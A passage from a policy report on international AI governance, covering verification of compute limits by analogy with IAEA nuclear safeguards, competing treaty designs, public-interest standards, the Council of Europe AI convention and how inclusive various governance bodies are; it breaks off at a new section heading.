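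Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, chose to keep control of the speech data it collected. In 2018 it gathered more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, with the help of about 2,500 people, and built its own speech recogniser. It lets others use the recordings only in ways that benefit Māori. The volunteers might have contributed less if they had expected a foreign company to sell the results back to them.

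Both sides have a point because they are concerned with different people. Kinyarwanda speakers gain from any good product in their language, but a local company may lose if its recordings are made public, since they could be the one thing a large competitor lacks. Opening the data is therefore easiest to justify where no local company is likely to build the product.

Datasets can also be partly open. ODET describes a South African speech dataset that African researchers can use for free, while everyone else pays a fee that supports new recordings. Charging for access avoids having to calculate later how much each recording contributed to a model. But some developers may use the recordings without paying, and it is difficult to prove from a finished model that it was trained on them. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary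 names only the larger public datasets. Provenance standards like those the UN AI Advisory Body proposed would make such licences easier to enforce, provided they covered small datasets and someone independent of the developer could check the records.

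## Verification and enforcement

Most of what regulators know about frontier models, including summaries of their training data, comes from the developers themselves. The EU, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but it relies on the companies' own figures. As Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check those figures.

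Suppose governments agree that a company needs permission to use more than 10²⁶ operations on a single training run. They could police the rule in four ways, each more intrusive than the last:

- Self-reporting: the company tells its government how many operations it used, and other governments take the number on trust. Voluntary incident reports work like this too.
- Peer review: officials from other countries examine whether the government has a suitable law and applies it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, reviews its members in this way and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The reviewers look at the regulator's work, not at the company's machines.
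- Verification: inspectors gather evidence of their own, for example by counting chips and reading power meters, and compare it with the company's figures.
- Enforcement: somebody makes the violator pay, through a fine, a ban on buying chips or sanctions against its country.

### How nuclear inspectors work

Most plans for verifying an AI agreement borrow from the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The UN AI Advisory Body counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The system has four steps:

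1. Declaration: a government lists its nuclear material and the sites that hold it.
2. Accounting: each plant keeps books. If it starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left.
3. Inspection: inspectors weigh and sample the material, and check the agency's seals and cameras. If they find only 107 kg, they have to work out whether the missing 3 kg is a measurement error or a theft. The agency assumes that 8 kg may be enough for a bomb.
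4. Referral: the agency's board can pass a violation to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December.

The system has had serious failures. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly beside buildings that inspectors regularly visited. The agency has since asked governments to let inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs there. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement behind most safeguards, and tested a bomb three years later.

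Like nuclear material, AI chips are expensive and hard to make, and their supply chain is even more concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

Chips, unlike plutonium, give off no radiation, so detectors at a border cannot find them. Accounting for them is also harder, because a company that breaks a training limit still has all its chips when inspectors count them, whereas plutonium put into a bomb is missing from the store. Inspectors would therefore have to track how the company used its chips, hour by hour, as well as how many it owns. A thief can also copy a finished model and leave the original in place.

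### Three designs

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same three tasks as the IAEA: writing standards, monitoring compliance and spreading the benefits of the technology. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply, since its members would sell the newest chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Countries could not easily avoid this by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date within a few years. The members could start with a registry of chips, which would need reports from only six companies. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China, in which case it would mostly verify countries that already trust each other.

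*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying governments instead of inspecting companies. The model is civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. An International AI Organization would audit AI regulators in a similar way. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI developed in uncertified countries, and would not sell chips to those countries.

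To keep its certificate, a country might also have to write these trade restrictions into its own law. This would solve a common problem with sanctions, which is that every government hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them. The restrictions would apply automatically, and a government that didn't want to impose them would have to change the law. But customs officers can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than a download. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that if one key market left, others might follow.

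The strictest design is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would plausibly lead to human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training Llama 3.1 took 38 times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. A council would govern the treaty, starting with only the United States and China as members, each with a veto.

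| Design | What a government would have to do | What a company would have to do | If a country refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Regulate frontier training, admit the agency's monitors, track advanced chips | Announce frontier runs and assess their risks first, protect its models from theft, report how it uses large data centres, share safety tests | It cannot import the newest chips |
| Trager and colleagues | Adopt the international standards, prove that it enforces them, restrict trade with uncertified countries | Obtain licences as a developer, for models above roughly 10²⁴ operations, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips | It loses access to markets and chips |
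| Scher and colleagues | Ban large training runs, find existing chips, restrict some AI research | Stop frontier training, move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility | Sanctions, then "other means" of disrupting its work |

A ban also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies when the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the limit. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct, so members would have some time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building one.

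### What an inspector could see

Whether inspectors would notice a forbidden training run depends partly on how long it lasts. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the speed used earlier for the H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
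| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

An inspector who came twice a year would catch the 289-day run in progress but could easily miss the 29-day one. The IAEA faces a similar problem and times its inspections by how quickly a state could make a bomb, which means about once a month for separated plutonium. The largest data centres would need closer monitoring than that, probably with permanent on-site instruments.

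The same arithmetic explains the limit of 16 H100s in Scher and colleagues' treaty. A cluster of that size would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, but about five years to reach the banned level.

Large data centres are hard to hide. With cooling, 100,000 H100 chips would draw roughly 130 megawatts, and training tends to keep power use high for weeks. Satellites can detect the power lines, the cooling equipment and the heat. Inside a data centre, an inspector could compare serial numbers with a registry, check how the chips are connected, and ask for records of who used them.

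Ansari reports that software using such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who is trying to hide something. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other intensive computing, such as a climate simulation. None of this evidence shows what a model is learning to do, so inspectors would have to test the model itself to find out whether it was dangerous.

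### Why a fixed limit weakens

The falling cost of reaching a given level of ability also weakens a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

in four years. A thousand chips could do that in 36 days, without coming near a limit of 10²⁶. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold on its own.

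Models also gain ability from sources other than training. Ansari points out that a model can often do better if it spends more computing time on each answer, and that a developer can use a large model to teach a small one cheaply. A limit on training counts neither the extra computing time nor the work that went into the large model.

Governments could lower the limit by two-thirds every year, but they would then have to inspect ever smaller data centres and eventually ordinary research groups. A limit that only triggers safety tests could become outdated without much harm, provided regulators can also demand tests of smaller models that worry them. A ban with a fixed limit has no such fallback, so it would permit more capable models each year.

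For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check what these people do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas, which gives inspectors something to look for. It also notes that AI will probably automate much of the research, so fewer people would know what was going on and interviews would reveal less.

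Deciding which research to ban would also be hard. A method that halves the cost of training a medical chatbot may do the same for a dangerous model. This makes the research ban the least convincing part of the treaty, although without it the limit on training would gradually lose its effect.

### Which checks are ready

Ansari assessed 20 ways of checking or controlling AI hardware and sorted them by how close they are to use:

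- Ready now: cloud companies' records, rough monitoring of electricity use, physical inspection of data centres, and export controls.
- Possible with more engineering: chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, and software that estimates where a chip is.
- In need of research: counters inside chips that record how much work they do, mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches for disabling chips from a distance.
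- Speculative: chips that start a large training run only after several governments have approved it.

The checks that are ready mostly help a government oversee companies on its own territory, while those that a treaty between rivals needs most are the least developed. Physical inspection is an important exception. Ansari cites an estimate that new features inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If the work began now, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By Ansari's pessimistic estimate, chip making could have spread to so many countries by about 2032 that nobody could impose such features on the whole industry.

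These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret government projects may be further along. Ansari also argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. IAEA seals work on the same principle. A treaty signed in the next few years would still depend mainly on people visiting buildings, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would begin with inspectors who have continuing access to the chips.

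### Objections and replies

Many governments would object to foreigners deciding what may run on computers in their country. Remote shutdown switches are the most sensitive case, because they could let the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, shut down data centres elsewhere. The IAEA has no such power over reactors, and it works only with the consent of the states it inspects. One proposed safeguard is to require several governments to approve any use of a switch, but Ansari found no detailed design for this. Trager and colleagues' plan is less intrusive because national regulators would do most of the inspecting. Finke argues that governments are more likely to keep an agreement if they have a lawful way out, though a treaty that members can leave in four months gives the others limited reassurance.

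Companies worry that inspections would expose their trade secrets. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason, and the convention still has no inspectors. Belfield suggests that AI inspectors could examine a random selection of chips only to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment, so they would learn little about the company's models. This is a good answer for rules on the amount of compute, but not for rules on safety, because inspectors can check compliance with those only by studying the models.

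The fear that governments will abuse inspections has some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Trager and colleagues note that states are also believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Governments could misuse the same powers at home, for example by tracking researchers they dislike or making licences so expensive that only the largest companies can afford them.

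Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty carries such risks, but reply that a race to superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. This reply will persuade only those who think superintelligence is coming. Limiting inspections to very large clusters, using inspectors from several countries and publishing the findings would be more widely acceptable safeguards. Strong evidence would matter most under Scher and colleagues' treaty, because it lets members go beyond sanctions to stop a violator, and a false accusation could therefore start a conflict.

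The most serious obstacle is that the United States or China may refuse to join. The United States voted against appointing a scientific panel that cannot even recommend policies, so it is unlikely to welcome inspectors soon. Even if both countries joined, the IAEA's last step would not work against them, because each can veto sanctions in the Security Council. Trade restrictions would hurt a small country, but few governments are in a position to cut themselves off from American AI. Finke assumes that little besides their reputation would hold the great powers to an agreement.

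Supporters reply that rivals have made such agreements before. Belfield recounts that the Soviet Union long refused inspections on its territory, and the arms-control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. If the United States or China cheated, the real penalty would probably be that the other resumed training too. Verification would then need to give warning before the cheater gained a large lead, which leaves little time when a training run takes 29 days. Scher and colleagues also expect that without enforcement elsewhere, another country would catch up within a couple of years, so an agreement between the two would not be enough for long.

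### Why the UN did not recommend an agency

The UN AI Advisory Body's terms of reference invited it to make detailed recommendations for a new international agency, but in its final report it decided not to recommend one for the time being. One reason was governments' reluctance to pay for an agency or give it powers. Another was that the Advisory Body doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. Under the IAEA's founding bargain, countries got help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy in return for giving up weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide. The Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither. That is a strong argument against a treaty on all military uses of AI, but a weaker one against inspecting frontier training, which is still expensive and hard to hide.

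The Advisory Body named developments that might justify an agency later, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. It did not say who would decide whether one of these had occurred, or how. It acknowledged that waiting for a threat could leave too little time. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

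Some preparation could begin without a treaty. Governments could set up chip registries and let each other's experts carry out trial inspections at a few data centres, which would show what inspectors can learn and which secrets they might expose. The Advisory Body suggested only that experts keep watch. The Panel's civilian mandate would stop it from reporting on a military system that met one of these conditions.

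## Protecting the public interest

Inspectors can find out how much computing power a company used to train a model, but their measurements can't tell anyone whether the company should be free to publish it. Proposals for an international body often say that such decisions should serve the public interest. The phrase has at least three meanings:

- Welfare: the public interest is the sum of everyone's well-being, so a large gain for many people can outweigh a loss for a few.
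- Rights: each person has claims, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, that gains for other people do not override.
- Fair procedure: a decision serves the public interest if those who made it worked openly, heard the people it affects, gave reasons and allowed an appeal.

### One release, three answers

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a powerful model (all figures here are invented). Clinics, schools and start-ups could then run it cheaply and adapt it to their own languages, a benefit of 500 units over five years. But users can strip out the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back. Some people will almost certainly use it to make sexual images of several thousand women without their consent, a harm of 50 units. There is also a 2% chance that it will help someone carry out an attack that does 10,000 units of harm.

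Adding up welfare favours release, because

500 − 50 − (0.02 × 10,000) = 250.

The answer changes only if the chance of an attack exceeds 4.5%.

In that sum, cheaper software for millions of people cancels out the harm to the women. Someone who puts rights first would reject that trade-off and would want the company to remove the model's ability to make such images before releasing it. But rights can also support release, because a UN treaty on economic and social rights recognises everyone's right to share in the benefits of scientific progress.

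Fair procedure implies that a company's board should not decide alone on the release for people in other countries who had no say. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar complaint when he opened the Dialogue in July, warning of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent". A public hearing might still approve the release over the women's objections, or refuse it even though the sum is positive.

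All three views can support a delay. Suppose outside testers take six months and have a 50% chance of detecting the danger if the model would enable the attack. Their review would prevent 100 units of expected harm. The delay would lose about 45 units, a tenth of the net benefits, and blocking the release when they find the danger would lose another 5 on average. The review would therefore bring a net gain of about 50 units, and it would also give the company time to fix the images and the public time to object. For a model with a 0.1% chance of enabling such an attack, the same review would prevent only 5 units of expected harm, so on welfare grounds it makes sense only for the most dangerous models.

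The same conflict appears in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), a joint assessment of the Dialogue by five civil society coalitions. The coalitions support open models under "pro-commons governance", but they also want governments to ban or suspend AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They don't say which position should prevail if an open model increases that threat, although the precautionary approach they ask for suggests the ban.

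### Why "do no harm" was not enough

The UN AI Advisory Body made governing AI in the public interest the second of five guiding principles in its interim report. It considered "do no harm" necessary but not sufficient. Suppose software that detects tuberculosis would cost $2 million to build, bring its maker $500,000 and save patients $10 million. No company will build it, and a rule against harm doesn't require anyone to.

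The UN also summarised the principle as a broader accountability framework for the companies that build, deploy and control AI. The Advisory Body thought that self-regulation alone could not hold these companies accountable, and called for binding norms that member states enforce. Competition is a good reason to agree. A company that delays a release for six months loses customers to rivals that don't, so a voluntary promise is least reliable when keeping it would lose the company money. *Responsible AI Governance*, a response to the interim report, also favours legally binding norms and would use international human rights law to assess harm and assign responsibility.

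But norms that states enforce do little to protect people from their own governments, a common worry among the experts in the UN's 2024 survey.

The UN AI Advisory Body restated the principle in its final report, but none of the report's seven recommendations would produce a binding norm. The Global Digital Compact is not binding either. In it, governments called on technology companies to assess their effects on human rights and give people access to remedies. They also recognised an advisory service on digital issues in the UN human rights office, a more modest version of a mechanism Guterres had proposed in 2023. Two years later, the coalitions were still asking for enough money for the office to provide the service.

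### A treaty with one ratification

The nearest thing to the binding norms in the interim report is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a 46-country organisation, separate from the UN and the EU, that oversees the European Court of Human Rights. It began work on the convention in 2022 and opened it for signature in September 2024.

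The full text appears in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025). Each country that joins must:

- assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and where appropriate require tests before first use;
- make sure that people whose rights a system significantly affects can get enough information to contest its decisions, and can complain to an authority;
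- consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights;
- give an independent body the powers and resources to oversee compliance;
- report to the other members within two years, and periodically after that.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but its duties are weaker for other companies, where each government can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, so its delays to that law also delay its implementation of the convention.

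The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt too. When a company is about to publish a model's weights, the main safeguard is therefore the government's duty to require tests "where appropriate", and a government could decide that they aren't. Members settle disputes by negotiation, and the convention creates no court or international complaints procedure. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that, on the day Britain signed, commentators complained of loopholes and a lack of enforcement.

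The convention is not yet in force. Twenty countries and the EU had signed it by September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the convention still needs at least four more ratifications, including all three from members. If the last of these came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

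No African country has signed the Council of Europe convention, and neither has China or India. The United States signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it. The Council of Europe counts all the G7 countries among the signatories in a leaflet, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature.

### A standard that needs staff

None of the four lists of functions compared earlier includes protecting the public interest, and the omission is probably right, because the public interest is better understood as a standard for judging how a body performs its other functions. Sharing computing power, for example, can serve the public or mainly the company that supplies it. A separate public-interest department would end up repeating other departments' work. But a standard has little effect unless someone has the job of applying it. Companies, for instance, employ auditors even though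 they expect honest accounts from every department.

The standard implies at least four concrete tasks, most of which belong mainly to national authorities:

| Task | National authorities | What an international body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Require one before a ministry or hospital uses a system | A common template, so that developers don't start again in each country |
| Complaints | Hear the person affected | A way to get evidence from developers abroad |
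| Remedies | Order a correction or compensation | Model rules on who is liable |
| Public investment | Pay for useful tools that companies won't build | Shared funding for tools that many countries need |

Complaints best show why international cooperation matters. Suppose a woman in Ghana loses her disability benefit because software flagged her claim as suspicious. The ministry licensed the software from a French company, which built it on an American model. A Ghanaian authority can make the ministry reconsider her claim, but finding the cause of the error and preventing another may require records from all three countries. The Global Network Initiative's coalitions want governments to cooperate in tracing harms to particular design choices and dividing responsibility along the supply chain.

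The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies offer a partial precedent for an international AI complaints office. Each government that follows them must run a contact point where people can complain about a company's conduct, including its conduct abroad. The contact point offers mediation and publishes the outcome, but it can't order compensation. An AI complaints office would probably have the same limit. It could still help by passing requests for evidence between regulators, and leave the judgments to national courts.

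Impact assessments can easily become a formality, especially when the seller of a system assesses its own product. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations vie to shape* (2026). One check the coalitions suggest is raising AI in the Universal Periodic Review, where governments question each UN member about its human rights record. This needs no new treaty, but each country is reviewed only about every five years, so it suits national laws better than individual products.

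### What the lawyers missed in Geneva

Human rights are one of the Dialogue's official subjects (Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, 2025). Before the meeting, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked governments to look beyond "AI safety" to harms people already experience, especially in the Global South.

In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyers Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns examined the participants' statements. They found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), Türkiye, Japan, or a group of governments that promotes capacity building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to international human rights law. The lawyers concluded that governments disagree on whether a rights-based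 approach is needed. They also found no agreement on basic principles, and very little on which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security.

Their method measures what governments chose to emphasise in a short speech, which is weak evidence of what those governments will accept. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention, and Australia has not. The main thing the lawyers did find in common was a wish for universal access to AI and the ability to set conditions on it. This is closer to human rights than it sounds, because there is a right to share in scientific progress. But it does not help people who already have access to AI, or are subject to it, and need protection from it.

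The coalitions similarly complained that discussion of human rights was uneven across the sessions and that civil society had few chances to engage governments directly. They wanted the official summary to acknowledge that human rights law already applies to AI, and to list uses that governments should ban or suspend, including biometric mass surveillance and some forms of social scoring.

### Who guards the body

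Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, which reduces its political weight. No government can therefore strike out a criticism, but outsiders have to trust the co-chairs' choices about what to include. Participants at an event described in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* asked for more transparency about who shapes the agenda and the material that feeds into it. Publishing every submission, with a note on how the co-chairs used it, would be an easy improvement.

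Staying independent of companies is harder, because they have the expertise and the money. In October 2026 the Council of Europe signed an agreement with Microsoft to cooperate on promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). Microsoft sells AI systems to governments that have signed the Council's AI convention, so it has an interest in how strictly they interpret it. Nothing suggests that Microsoft has influenced the convention, which was finished two years before the agreement. An organisation that makes such agreements should publish them, along with any payments, and keep the company out of decisions about its products.

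The World Health Organization refuses to work with the tobacco industry. An AI body could not copy that rule, since it would need developers' help to test their models. It could instead refuse gifts from developers and charge them compulsory fees, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug makers. A company that dislikes a decision can't withhold such a fee. Fees don't remove industry's influence, however, because the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the companies whenever Congress renews the fees. Disclosure rules help only if outsiders can see the disclosures, and the UN's scientific panel doesn't have to publish those its members make.

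People also need a way to complain about the body itself. UN organisations generally have immunity in national courts. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people, American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because of this immunity. An AI body could cause harm too, for instance by approving a faulty test that hospitals rely on. Canales and colleagues note that Gavi, the vaccine partnership, lets people report wrongdoing in the programmes it funds. The World Bank goes further. Its Inspection Panel investigates complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them, and reports to the Bank's board rather than to the managers who ran the project. An AI body could have a similar panel from the start, but the panel could only recommend remedies, and the governments on the board would have to agree to pay for them.

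## Inclusivity

A complaints panel depends on the governments that sit on the body's board, so people harmed by a faulty test would do better if their own government had a seat. A seat is one of four things people mean when they call an international body inclusive. For a country such as Malawi, the questions are:

- Membership: may Malawi join?
- Influence: once it has joined, can it change a decision?
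- Participation: can a Malawian university, company or farmers' union take part as well as the government?
- Benefits: do people in Malawi gain anything from the body's work?

The proposals combine these meanings in different ways. The UN AI Advisory Body wanted governance to be "universal, networked and rooted in adaptive multi-stakeholder collaboration", which covers membership and participation. Its first principle adds benefits for all. The *Terms of Reference* (2022) of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which is linked to the OECD, name inclusion as a goal but base the group on the "like-mindedness" of its members. WAICO's founding agreement promises "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

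### The 118 countries left out

For its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body counted how many UN members had taken part in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20 (both 2019), the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention (2022–2024), a GPAI declaration (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024). Only the G7 countries had taken part in all seven, while another 68 had taken part in at least one and 118 in none.

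| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

A country counted only if its own government had taken part, so membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The choice of initiatives matters more, because the Advisory Body left out regional agreements and everything from the UN, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every country had adopted. Including that document alone would have cut the 118 almost to zero. The figure is a good measure of who was missing from diplomacy led by rich countries, but not of who had no part in AI governance. It is also a poor measure of power, since Italy scores seven and China two.

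Participation has widened since 2024. Every UN member can now attend the Dialogue, and one of its co-chairs each year is from a developing country. El Salvador, which held that post in 2026, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which the United Nations has named for 2027, were both among the 118.

WAICO has brought in countries that took no part in the seven initiatives. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African countries among the first 29 signatories. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, three of them African, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That makes 13 African signatories, whereas only six African countries had taken part in any of the seven initiatives. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese government briefing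 reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026).

No Western country has signed. Many countries that previously belonged to no international AI governance initiative have now joined at least one, but outside the UN they still rarely meet the G7 countries as equals.

### How five bodies score

The scores below are judgements based on each body's rules and record. GPAI's scores are based on its 2022 rules, although it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024 and then had 44 members.

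| Body | Membership | Influence | Participation | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue and Panel | Good: all UN members may attend the Dialogue | Partial: equal standing, but no binding decisions | Partial: many organisations attend, with little direct exchange | Poor: free reports, but no money or compute |
| GPAI | Partial: existing members vote on applicants | Good: members have equal votes | Good: experts hold half the steering seats | Partial: research and tools |
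| G7 process | Poor: seven countries, plus guests | Poor: guests have no vote | Partial: strong access for large companies | Poor: a public code of conduct, but no duty to share |
| Safety institutes' network | Poor: ten members, without China | Partial: a few institutes run the tests | Poor: mostly government bodies | Partial: public testing guides |
| WAICO | Good: any state may join | Unclear: a Council decides, and China is the host | Poor: no observer seats for companies or civil society | Unproven: promised, but not yet delivered |

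Every row has at least one weak entry, yet every body could still describe itself as inclusive. GPAI, for example, admits only applicants that show a commitment to its shared values and are approved by a two-thirds majority of ministers from its member countries. It treats both its members and outside experts fairly. Six of the twelve seats on its steering committee go to experts, including one each from civil society and the trade unions. One of the six government seats is reserved for a developing country.

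GPAI's members also pay for its secretariat in equal shares unless the other members grant an exception. Germany and Senegal were both members, though Germany's economy is more than a hundred times the size of Senegal's. The UN charges its members roughly according to their ability to pay, which is fairer to small countries.

Any state can join WAICO, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), and the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. A non-governmental group, such as a Malawian farmers' union, would have to rely on its government to represent it unless the Council invited it into a working group.

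The G7 has gone furthest in including companies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders had a working lunch at the June 2026 summit with the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. France also invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt.

UN agencies also favour companies in some of their work. In July the ITU helped launch a commission of about 44 people, including heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. A body can include many such stakeholders and still hear little from the people its decisions affect.

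### What a vote is worth

Countries can have equal votes without having equal influence. In the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote, the 118 countries alone would have a simple majority and would need only 11 more votes for two-thirds. They could outvote all the countries with frontier developers but could not force any of them to comply.

Weighting votes by power causes the opposite problem. Tanner and colleagues report, citing the UN's scientific panel, that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If votes followed those shares, most countries' votes would almost never matter. The United States could decide every simple-majority vote alone. If decisions needed 80%, it could block anything, and it could pass anything with the support of either China or countries holding half of the remaining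 10%.

Under unanimity, every member can protect itself by blocking a decision. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* finds that this makes it easier to persuade states to join and comply, but slows decisions. Unanimity is most common in smaller organisations and those that deal with security.

Equal votes for states are also very unequal for people. India has 1.4 billion inhabitants and Saint Kitts and Nevis about 50,000.

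### Who came to Geneva

The first Dialogue is the best available test of how a universal forum works in practice. The UN promised "all 193 United Nations Member States" on its registration page but later counted delegations from 163 countries, so at least 30 members stayed away. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative reports that straight after the meeting the co-chairs gave a figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, which was presumably an early count.

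The United States took part at a low level, with a White House adviser speaking for it. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the country as outside the Dialogue or on its edge. If China and the United States had both sent heads of government, the rules of the meeting would have stayed the same, but other countries would have had more reason to take the results seriously.

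The written consultation beforehand reached more widely, drawing over 1,500 submissions. Aneja and Gupta note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, though this is less striking given that about three-quarters of the world's people live there. Civil society sent in more than any other group.

The submissions also show that one kind of inclusion can work against another. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Adding governments would therefore probably push the agenda towards skills and computing power, and adding organisations would push it towards safety.

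Speaking time was scarce. In the thematic sessions, governments and organisations could speak after a panel discussion if they had signed up beforehand. The two six-hour days gave 12 hours in total. Three minutes for each of the 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours, and three minutes for each of a thousand organisations would have taken another 50, so most people in the hall could only listen.

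In a report published by the Global Network Initiative, civil society coalitions found that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented, though they gave no figures. They asked the UN to confirm speakers clearly, settle panel changes at least two weeks ahead, and let people contribute even if they cannot attend or get a chance to speak.

They also asked for help with visas. Registration stayed open until 25 June, 11 days before the meeting, but a Swiss visa normally takes up to 15 days, so the last people to register could not have counted on getting one in time. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains that non-governmental participants also needed accreditation and that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity.

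### What it costs a small delegation

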